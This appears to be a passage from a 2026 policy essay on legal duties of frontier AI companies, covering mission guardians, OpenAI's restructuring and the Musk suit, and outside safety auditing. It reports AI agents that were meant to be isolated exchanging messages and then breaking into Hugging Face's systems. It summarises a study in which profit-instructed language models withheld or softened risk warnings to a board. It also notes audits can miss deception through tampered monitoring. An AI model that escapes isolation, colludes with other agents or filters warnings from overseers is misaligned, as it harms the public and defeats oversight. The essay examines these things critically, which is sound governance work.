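Most critics worry that people in the trustees' position will do too little, because they get no reward for pursuing the mission while founders, investors and employees paid in stock all push for profit. Fried and Reiter share that worry, but argue that such people may also do too much. They use the term "mission guardians" for people whom investors did not choose but who can override investors to serve a company's mission. Guardians are "agents without principals", because nobody can replace them for poor judgment. Nobody can tie their pay to success either, since there is no agreed way to measure benefits to humanity. Guardians may therefore harm investors and set back their own cause at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

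Their leading example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-seat board with nine independent directors, who would choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block uses of its trademark that they reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. The directors say their objections stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008.

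The arrangement broke down over Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under license since the late 1980s, and also sold it in territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2021 the independent directors got Ben & Jerry's to announce, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's license because selling in those territories was inconsistent with its values. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors publicly disowned the statement. Israeli law made their position harder because it forbids companies to sell in Israel while refusing customers in the territories.

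At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him the rights he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories permanently. The directors' attempt to end sales in the territories had thus helped to make them permanent. The directors sued Unilever in July over the transfer, settled in December, and sued again in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out the settlement. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate company.

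The evidence that the directors harmed Unilever's investors is weaker. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short period around the announcement. But Unilever released disappointing results at about the same time, and the news story they cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. The directors also won some concessions. Unilever agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers, although the directors later accused it of breaking that promise. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

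The independent directors had a say over the brand, so Unilever got around them by handing part of the business to someone else. An AI company could do much the same by transferring its best model to a business outside its guardians' control. That is presumably why Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain transfers.

The other lesson is that a broad mission does little to constrain a trustee. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which centered on causes such as sustainable farming and which the company's articles described as "nonpartisan". A mission to benefit humanity is broader, and a trustee could cite it to support almost any cause.

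### Three companies

Fried and Reiter's second case of double trouble is OpenAI. Its nonprofit directors nearly wiped out its investors by firing Sam Altman in 2023, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Anthropic, the third company with guardians of this kind, has had no such crisis.

Many other companies answer to a foundation or trust without much trouble. The Hershey Trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter consider these cases different from AI companies because the missions are closely aligned with investors' interests. The Hershey Trust supports a school for children from low-income families, so both the school and the investors gain when chocolate sells well. The trustees of an AI company, however, may have to support a decision that costs it billions. Bosch,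 Mozilla and Patagonia also have owners with missions, but they have no outside investors whose interests could conflict with those missions.

Fried and Reiter distinguish "fully insulated" guardians, whom investors cannot remove, from "partly insulated" ones like Anthropic's. Both companies with fully insulated guardians had very public meltdowns. But two cases are too few to show how often such guardians fail, and Fried and Reiter do not claim that they always will. Ben & Jerry's also avoided open conflict for about twenty years, and a boycott by an ice cream company is only loosely similar to a decision to hold back a dangerous model. The cases do show that, besides good intentions and a secure position, guardians need to understand how the company, its owners and its staff can respond.

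Fried and Reiter expect the kill switch to deter Anthropic's trustees from doing too much, though they accept that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can help society much, because competitors will rush to take any profitable business those companies turn down. That is another reason to prefer a duty on every frontier AI company. So is their warning to regulators not to count on companies to install strong guardians voluntarily.

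### If a public officer could sue the trustees

Suppose Delaware's legislature gave the state's attorney general the right to enforce the trust's terms, as attorneys general already do for charities. The trustees would then answer to someone who represents the public.

The attorney general could do the most about plain neglect. If a board seat stayed empty for months, a court could order the trustees to fill it. The court could also remove a trustee who secretly held Anthropic stock, or order trustees to request safety results if they had never done so. A judge can check these facts without deciding what benefits humanity.

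A suit over the trustees' judgment would be much harder to win. Courts usually leave such decisions to trustees who act honestly and consider the relevant facts. If the trustees read the engineers' report about the water-treatment plants, discussed it and kept the directors who wanted to release the model anyway, they could defend the decision by saying that their purpose includes profit as well as safety. To change that result, the legislature would have to change the purpose too, for example by forbidding trustees to keep a director who had knowingly accepted a substantial risk of mass casualties for commercial reasons.

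The legislature would also have to deal with the kill switch. Otherwise stockholders could respond to a lawsuit by abolishing the trust, and the duty would end because there would be no trustees left to owe it. The legislature could prevent this by requiring court approval to end or weaken the trust. Investors would probably object, since they would lose the protection that Fried and Reiter consider the best feature of the arrangement.

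An attorney general might restrain guardians who do too much, but could also join a political fight. The states that sold their Unilever securities were punishing a company for a position its guardians had taken. Letting the attorney general seek damages only for dishonesty, and court orders otherwise, would at least make people less afraid to serve as trustees.

Even with these changes, the duty would have the same gap as the California initiative, because a company could avoid it by not setting up a trust. A duty on the companies themselves would close that gap, and trustees could help enforce it because they can demand documents that an attorney general may not know exist. If Anthropic's trustees discovered that the company had skipped a required test, the law could let them report it to the regulator despite any promise of confidentiality.

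## What did OpenAI's duty to its charitable mission achieve?

OpenAI appears to be the only frontier AI company with directors whom a public officer can sue for neglecting humanity's interests, because it began as a charity and attorneys general can enforce its purpose. Its history is therefore the closest thing to a test of a public fiduciary duty. The duty did little to help OpenAI's board when it fired the chief executive in 2023. In 2025, however, it gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California the leverage to keep the business under its nonprofit's control, although they let investors' interests count in most decisions.

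### What the certificate and the Charter required

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public's benefit and not for "the private gain of any person". Its purpose, according to its certificate of incorporation as amended in April 2020, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

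A charity's purpose binds its directors much more tightly than a public benefit corporation's mission does. In the leading Delaware case, Oberly v. Kirby (1991), the state's Supreme Court held that the people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Under Oberly, an action that clearly threatens the charity's goals exceeds the corporation's powers, even if directors with no conflict of interest approved it. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general from more than 30 law professors, Nobel laureates, former OpenAI employees and others, relies heavily on the case. OpenAI's directors could pay investors a return only as a means of serving the charitable purpose, so they could not accept more danger to the public in exchange for a higher return.

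The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Charity law does not require a narrower class of beneficiaries.

The phrase "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity comes from OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, but it adds little to the directors' legal duties. Their duty comes from the certificate and from charity law, so they would owe it even without the Charter. A court might use the Charter as evidence of what the certificate means, but Delaware courts consider such evidence only when a certificate is ambiguous. California courts are somewhat more willing to consider it.

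Another sentence in the Charter would be more useful to a judge. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A court could find out whether OpenAI had stopped competing, though it would have to decide which rivals qualified.

### Limited profits

OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, but by 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computers and staff. It set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

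OpenAI added rules that let only a minority of the nonprofit's directors hold a financial stake in the subsidiary and barred those directors from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees also signed agreements that the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". These contracts gave the Charter more legal force than it had alone. Altman told Congress in 2023 that AGI would be the nonprofit's to govern, and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

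As written, this duty was stricter than the model duty proposed earlier, because it put the mission before profit in every decision, not just those about catastrophic risks. But the nonprofit now depended on employees who owned valuable stakes in the subsidiary, and on Microsoft, which supplied most of the money and computers.

### The board fires Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman, who they said had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave the public almost no further explanation. Nearly all of the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in doubt. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

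Toner may have been right about the law. A charity's directors do not have to preserve a business that no longer serves the charity's purpose, and the investors had agreed that the mission would come before their profits. But Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The duty let OpenAI's directors act against investors' interests, but it could not make anyone work for the board. A fiduciary duty binds only the people who owe it, and neither OpenAI's engineers nor Microsoft owed one to humanity. The directors' silence also made it hard for the public, or an attorney general, to take their side.

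The episode is limited evidence of how a dispute over safety would play out. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. Employees might behave differently if a board held back one dangerous model and explained why.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the nonprofit had controlled the business since that November.

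### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would hold some shares, hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science, but it would have no more control over AI development than any other minority stockholder.

OpenAI's case was mainly about money. It could offer investors and employees only an unfamiliar claim to limited profits, while its competitors could offer ordinary shares. Some investors had insisted on the right to take their money back if OpenAI did not simplify its structure. OpenAI also said that shares in a successful business would make the nonprofit one of the "best resourced" in history. This is a serious argument even if only the mission matters, because the Charter says OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge to influence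 how AGI turns out.

The Not For Private Gain coalition replied that no price could make up for the loss of control. It compared OpenAI to a hypothetical nonprofit, set up to make nuclear technology safe, that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spent the proceeds on other good causes. In response to the argument about competition, the coalition said that helping OpenAI win serves humanity only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in front. It argued that the best reason to think so was the nonprofit's duty to the public, which the plan would remove.

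The letter also pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why investors who disliked the profit caps needed the nonprofit to give up control as well. Later events suggest they didn't. OpenAI eventually removed the caps but kept a weaker form of nonprofit control, and in March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to study the deal. Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated, because his office supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

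On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The open letter had appeared less than three weeks earlier, so the coalition may have helped, but only the attorneys general had a clear right to sue OpenAI over its duty to humanity.

OpenAI never accepted that it had been abandoning its purpose. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter sent to Bonta ten days after the announcement, OpenAI accused another group of nonprofits and labor leaders of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

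The new plan did not satisfy critics either. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, warned that choosing directors was not enough, because Delaware law would let the directors of a public benefit corporation favor profit over the mission, whoever chose them. They wanted the company's charter to put the mission first and an independent enforcer to hold the company to that.

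### The October 2025 terms

The attorneys general got part of that. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI is dated October 27, 2025, and Jennings announced very similar terms the next day. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new public benefit corporation through a special class of stock. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), so can a two-thirds vote of stockholders, which can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

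The most important term requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". In the earlier example of the water-treatment plants, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $300 million in sales that fixing the model would cost.

The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can demand changes or halt a release even when the release is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not serve on the company's board but can attend all of its meetings. Under the agreement, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over safety decisions, but the contract that creates this right is secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly which decisions count as safety or security.

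Other terms help the attorneys general monitor OpenAI:

- The Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction of its own rights.
- Bonta's office can hire experts to review such a change, at the Foundation's expense.
- Some of the Foundation's directors must be available to meet his staff twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter.
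- The company must publish a report on its mission every year, which Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations do not require.

If the parties disagree about the California agreement, a San Francisco court will decide.

The agreement also states that the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to its mission and its "public beneficiaries". No other frontier AI company seems to have anything this close to a public fiduciary duty that someone other than an investor can enforce. But the duty covers decisions the directors make for the Foundation, such as choosing the company's board or deciding whether to halt a model. The company's directors, most of whom are also Foundation directors, may still balance the mission against profit when they set prices, lobby governments or sell advertising.

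The California agreement covers the state's interests as well as humanity's. Its first term keeps both headquarters in California, and its preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. The official who enforces it is elected only by California's voters, and is therefore an imperfect representative of the whole world.

### What the Foundation kept and lost

| | From 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
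|---|---|---|---|
| When the mission comes before profit | In every decision | Never, by law | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the subsidiary | A minority stockholder's votes | Appoints directors, can remove them, and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
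| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | Probably the company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| What attorneys general can enforce | The directors' duty to put the mission first across the business | The duties of a charity with little say over AI | The Foundation directors' duties and the written terms |

OpenAI had to negotiate with two state governments for more than a year, gave up its original plan and accepted restrictions that Delaware law would not otherwise have imposed. An ordinary public benefit corporation would not have had to negotiate. xAI, for instance, simply voted to drop its public benefit status. OpenAI's charitable duty best explains the difference, because it gave public officials a right to object.

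OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, presented the restructuring as simplifying the company's structure while keeping the nonprofit in control, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* (2025). The company also says the Foundation could be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success".

The Foundation did get a much bigger stake than early reports had suggested. The $30 billion reported in January 2025 would have been 9 to 19 percent of OpenAI, depending on the valuation used. At October's valuation of about $500 billion, those percentages would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the company's growth alone cannot explain a stake of $130 billion. But the Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps, which could have been worth far more if AGI proved as lucrative as OpenAI expected. Since OpenAI has not disclosed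 the details of the caps or of the Foundation's right to more shares, outsiders cannot calculate whether the exchange was fair.

Under that right, the Foundation gets the extra shares only if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition fears that this could make the Foundation's own safety committee favor speed over safety.

The coalition said the result was "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but still contrary to the mission. It particularly regretted that the mission-only rule didn't cover lobbying and other commercial decisions, and that the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI. The coalition's account of who controls OpenAI seems the fairer one. Before 2025, a public officer could have objected to almost any decision that sacrificed the mission to profit, but the mission-only rule now covers just one category of decisions, whose limits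 are partly secret.

It is hard to say whether the attorneys general could have got more. A court might have ruled that Oberly v. Kirby forbade any loss of control, or it might have deferred to the directors' judgment that the mission needed money. The two officials avoided the risk of losing by settling, but they also left no precedent for other charities that build something valuable.

### Musk's lawsuit

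Elon Musk tried to enforce the mission as a donor. He had helped found OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, and Altman in a federal court in California, claiming they had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he wanted the nonprofit to receive up to $150 billion, Altman and Brockman to be removed, and the for-profit company to be dismantled.

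A lawyer for OpenAI answered that Musk had given his money without conditions and so "does not have a charitable trust to enforce". The jury never reached that defense, so the case did not test how far a donor can hold a charity to its founders' promises.

Musk had three years to sue, and he and OpenAI disagreed about when that period began. As the Daily Journal explains, OpenAI argued that he sued too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered this a factual dispute and left it to the jury.

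On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims "as untimely", according to Fortune (2026). Musk told reporters he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the judge suggested he would have a hard time.

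No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. The case shows how time limits can defeat a suit over a mission that changes gradually. A donor objecting in 2019 would have been challenging a structure that still put the mission first, but waiting to see how it developed risked missing the deadline.

Musk was also an awkward representative for the public because he owned a competing AI company. In April 2026, OpenAI urged both attorneys general to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

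### The first year under the agreement

The trial produced the best evidence so far that the nonprofit uses its powers. Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had resisted. This weakens Weissman's claim that the nonprofit never exerts control, at least on safety. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition's review of OpenAI's compliance, notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

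Taylor's testimony was less reassuring, because he described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". A week and a half before the verdict, a different coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, asked Bonta to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from the trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The agreement gives such a request some basis, because Bonta promised not to object only if OpenAI had left out no important facts.

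The safety committee may also lack the means to do its job. In November 2025 it had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the coalition organizer Tyler Whitmer. Ten months later, the coalition still found no sign of dedicated staff. A few part-time directors can stop a release that somebody brings to them, but they can hardly monitor all the work of thousands of employees and their AI agents between meetings.

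The Foundation's board still overlaps heavily with the company's. The 2025 terms required a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only the Foundation. On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, calls the appointment the "bare minimum" because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. But the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and gave the Foundation a director with expertise in the subject.

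The complaint that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is weaker. The report card bases it on the mission statement in OpenAI's tax form for 2024, where Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that the word "safely" had disappeared. The certificate, not the tax form, defines the directors' duty. The 2025 terms kept the purpose in the certificate unchanged and added a rule about safety that the certificate had never contained.

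The most serious test of that rule came when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The coalition's review describes several weeks of warnings. AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May. On June 27, staff investigating suspicious activity connected it to an evaluation but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4, some agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming testing on July 7. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realize for a week that its own models were responsible.

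If staff kept the tests going to save time or money, their decision would be hard to reconcile with the mission-only rule. But they may have misjudged the danger, which would be careless rather than disloyal. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings. The California agreement gives the committee wide authority over how the company develops models, but it does not specifically require the company to report accidents to the committee or the attorney general.

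After the attack, OpenAI had the safety committee oversee the investigation, published a technical report and paused some training and testing until it had better safeguards. A group of state attorneys general had meanwhile demanded that it preserve its records and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

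California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena in September and sued the Foundation and the company in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

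The front page of the complaint cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta could use the same laws against Google or Meta, which have no charitable mission, so the suit doesn't clearly show that OpenAI's charitable duty made the company easier to hold to account. The agreement's monitoring terms don't seem to have helped much either. Under them, Bonta's office was to receive "timely information" about OpenAI's operations before its regular meetings, but according to the complaint, even subpoenas produced little more than public documents, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

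## How would outside verification work with the duty?

Enforcers and courts cannot tell a careful company from a reckless one if they get as little evidence as California's attorney general says he got from OpenAI. Lawsuits let plaintiffs demand documents, but usually only after the harm has happened. A public fiduciary duty would therefore need external verification, in which independent people with access to non-public information check a company's claims and practices.

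### What outsiders can check now

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 technology companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for proof that they had kept these promises. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each question where its own publications showed it had done what it promised.

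The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. A high score proves little either, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies wrote about themselves. The study is better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of which companies kept their promises. More publication would help, but a description of a company's defenses detailed enough to check would also help thieves, so somebody has to inspect those defenses in private.

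### From a promise to a decision

Suppose the duty applies to the company in the earlier example, whose new model gives useful help to people attacking water-treatment plants. Information about that danger has to get from the engineers to people who can act on it. The steps below are illustrative and draw on several proposals.

The company needs a written commitment that it could clearly fail to meet, such as a promise not to release a model that helps untrained people take over a plant's controls. An auditor could not check whether the company had kept a promise to "take infrastructure risks seriously."

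The company then has to test the model. An auditor can repeat some of its tests and add others, but one starting from nothing would spend the few weeks available learning how the model behaves.

The results of outside verification have to reach the board. Otherwise, directors cannot act on the dangers it finds, and they could later plead ignorance. The oversight duty already requires directors to try to set up a reporting system, but such a system can still give them reassuring summaries.

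An independent auditor with access to non-public material checks what the board has heard, including whether the test was hard enough, whether the engineers tested the same model that the company plans to release, and whether the board's summary matches the raw results. Without an auditor, outsiders have to take the company's word on these points.

The auditor sends the finding to the board and the enforcer at the same time, so that the directors can't hide it but still have a chance to fix the problem before it turns into a legal dispute.

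The board must then act on the finding by a fixed date or give the enforcer written reasons for not acting. Auditors make mistakes, so directors should be free to disagree with them. But if the board didn't have to respond, a company could commission critical audits and ignore them. Written reasons would also help enforce the loyalty sentence in the model duty, because the enforcer could compare them with the directors' emails and the test results.

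### Warnings that never reach the board

Companies have begun to use AI systems to read internal reports and decide what deserves the directors' attention. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how business instructions affect that decision. Eight language models played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one document containing a worrying but ambiguous sign and recommended whether to tell the board. In one document, workplace safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that four was still below the number that required a report to the board.

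In 3,600 trials run by So, the models recommended telling the board 74.4 percent of the time when the instructions did not mention profit. Adding a paragraph that made profit the primary objective lowered the rate to 60.5 percent, although the same paragraph warned the models not to miss material risks. The rate was 66 percent with a version that also explained the downsides of reporting too much and too little. Models with profit instructions also rated the same facts as less severe, so a director who read their summaries would have received fewer warnings and a milder picture of the danger.

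The effect varied. Three of the eight models were barely more likely to dismiss a risk when told to pursue profit, and every model flagged obvious dangers regardless of its instructions. All eight date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The test also used one document at a time, while real assistants see more.

In a follow-up, four models were 6.4 percentage points more likely to dismiss a risk when told to pursue profit and safety together than when given no objective. An objective that So labels "stakeholder aligned" had the same effect. Both results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Telling the models to pursue safety alone made almost no difference. This evidence is weak, and it comes from software rather than directors, but it fits the worry that a duty to balance profit against other interests will often work like a duty to pursue profit.

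An auditor should therefore compare the board's papers with the underlying test results and read the instructions given to any AI system that helped prepare those papers.

### What auditors would examine

The most detailed plan for the audit itself is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Some work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could get more business if audits became common.

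The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and broader social effects such as addiction to chatbots. For each, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can give a false impression of the rest. A company might submit its best-behaved product while its staff use a riskier model internally. It might relax a filter a week after the audit. It might guard its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed, so a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards. Auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. A review limited to released products would have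 missed the tests in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how far to trust a conclusion. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, through queries, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between documents and practice |
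| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Safety documents, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of every model, and any system, process or decision they ask about | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion |
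| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought the first was achievable immediately and expected the second to be ready by mid-2026. They suggested that the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

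The first level would be too weak for the model duty, because the auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At the second level, they could confirm that the company had finished every required test before releasing a model and interview the people who decided to release it. These checks would catch carelessness and some self-serving decisions. A company that set out to deceive its auditors would probably succeed until the third level became practical.

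The paper points out that companies already share sensitive material with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. This is its answer to the objection companies will raise, that AI auditors could leak their secrets. The auditors could work on the company's premises, or run tests inside a protected computing environment that hides the model from the auditors and the auditors' questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only with small systems not in commercial use. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

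A finding can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Each finding should state which version and safeguards it covers, and should lapse when these change significantly. In the water-treatment example, a clean report on the model the engineers tested in May would not cover the one the company released in July with new tools.

Even the most expensive audits would cost a small fraction of the $300 million in sales that the company in that example stands to lose. Skilled people are harder to find. Brundage and colleagues estimated that organizations that specialize in safety evaluation, including government institutes, had only a few hundred full-time staff in total.

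### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers mostly decide which outsiders may examine their models and on what terms. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result may not get access to the next model. Financial auditors had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when firms competing for a client's business had reason to approve its accounts.

Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares in the company they examine and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. People who moved between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on an audit. Fees could not depend on the result, and audit firms should not rely too heavily on one client. In other industries, a client who supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees can raise doubts about its independence, but that limit may be impractical when there are so few frontier developers. The paper also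 calls for a body that could inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials, modeled on the board that Congress set up to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal.

These rules reduce the pressure on auditors, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. The paper suggests that insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy could pay for audits instead. It doesn't choose among them because there is little evidence on how well they work. Under a public duty, the best arrangement is probably for the regulator to assign the auditor and pay it from a levy, since the auditor collects evidence that someone may use against the company. The regulator could still pick auditors for political reasons, so it should have to choose from a list of accredited ones.

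Auditors also need the freedom to report what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the board and senior executives, and to regulators "in some cases". The public would see a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. That is not enough for a public duty, whose enforcer should always receive the full report. Illinois has the only American AI law that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026), and it gives the state's attorney general access to them. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed broader publication, with evaluators publishing their own review of a developer's risk report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Evaluators would have to protect confidential material but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including concerns about how the developer had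 treated them.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball, one of the 48 authors, had earlier proposed an incentive for companies to accept audits voluntarily in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private certifiers. A developer could choose one, meet its safety standards and be audited every year. In return, people harmed when someone misused the developer's model could not sue the developer for negligence or other torts (civil wrongs such as causing injury).

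A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in.

Ball argues that AI will support so many activities that its developers cannot be held responsible for everything users do with it, just as a telephone company does not have to compensate victims of fraud committed by phone. Without protection from this liability, judges and juries with no expertise in AI might set the first real safety standards case by case, after accidents. Ball also expects competing certifiers to find better and cheaper methods than a single agency would.

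Competition might also make certifiers lenient. A developer that wants legal protection at the lowest cost will look for the least demanding certifier, and certifiers that want clients will lower their standards to attract them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill based on the same idea, warned of "a race to the bottom" and an "inherent conflict of interest".

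To deter lax certification, Ball would let the commission revoke the license of a certifier that negligently approved a company whose model then caused a major harm. Every other developer that certifier had approved would lose legal protection too, so careful companies would avoid a certifier with a reputation for leniency.

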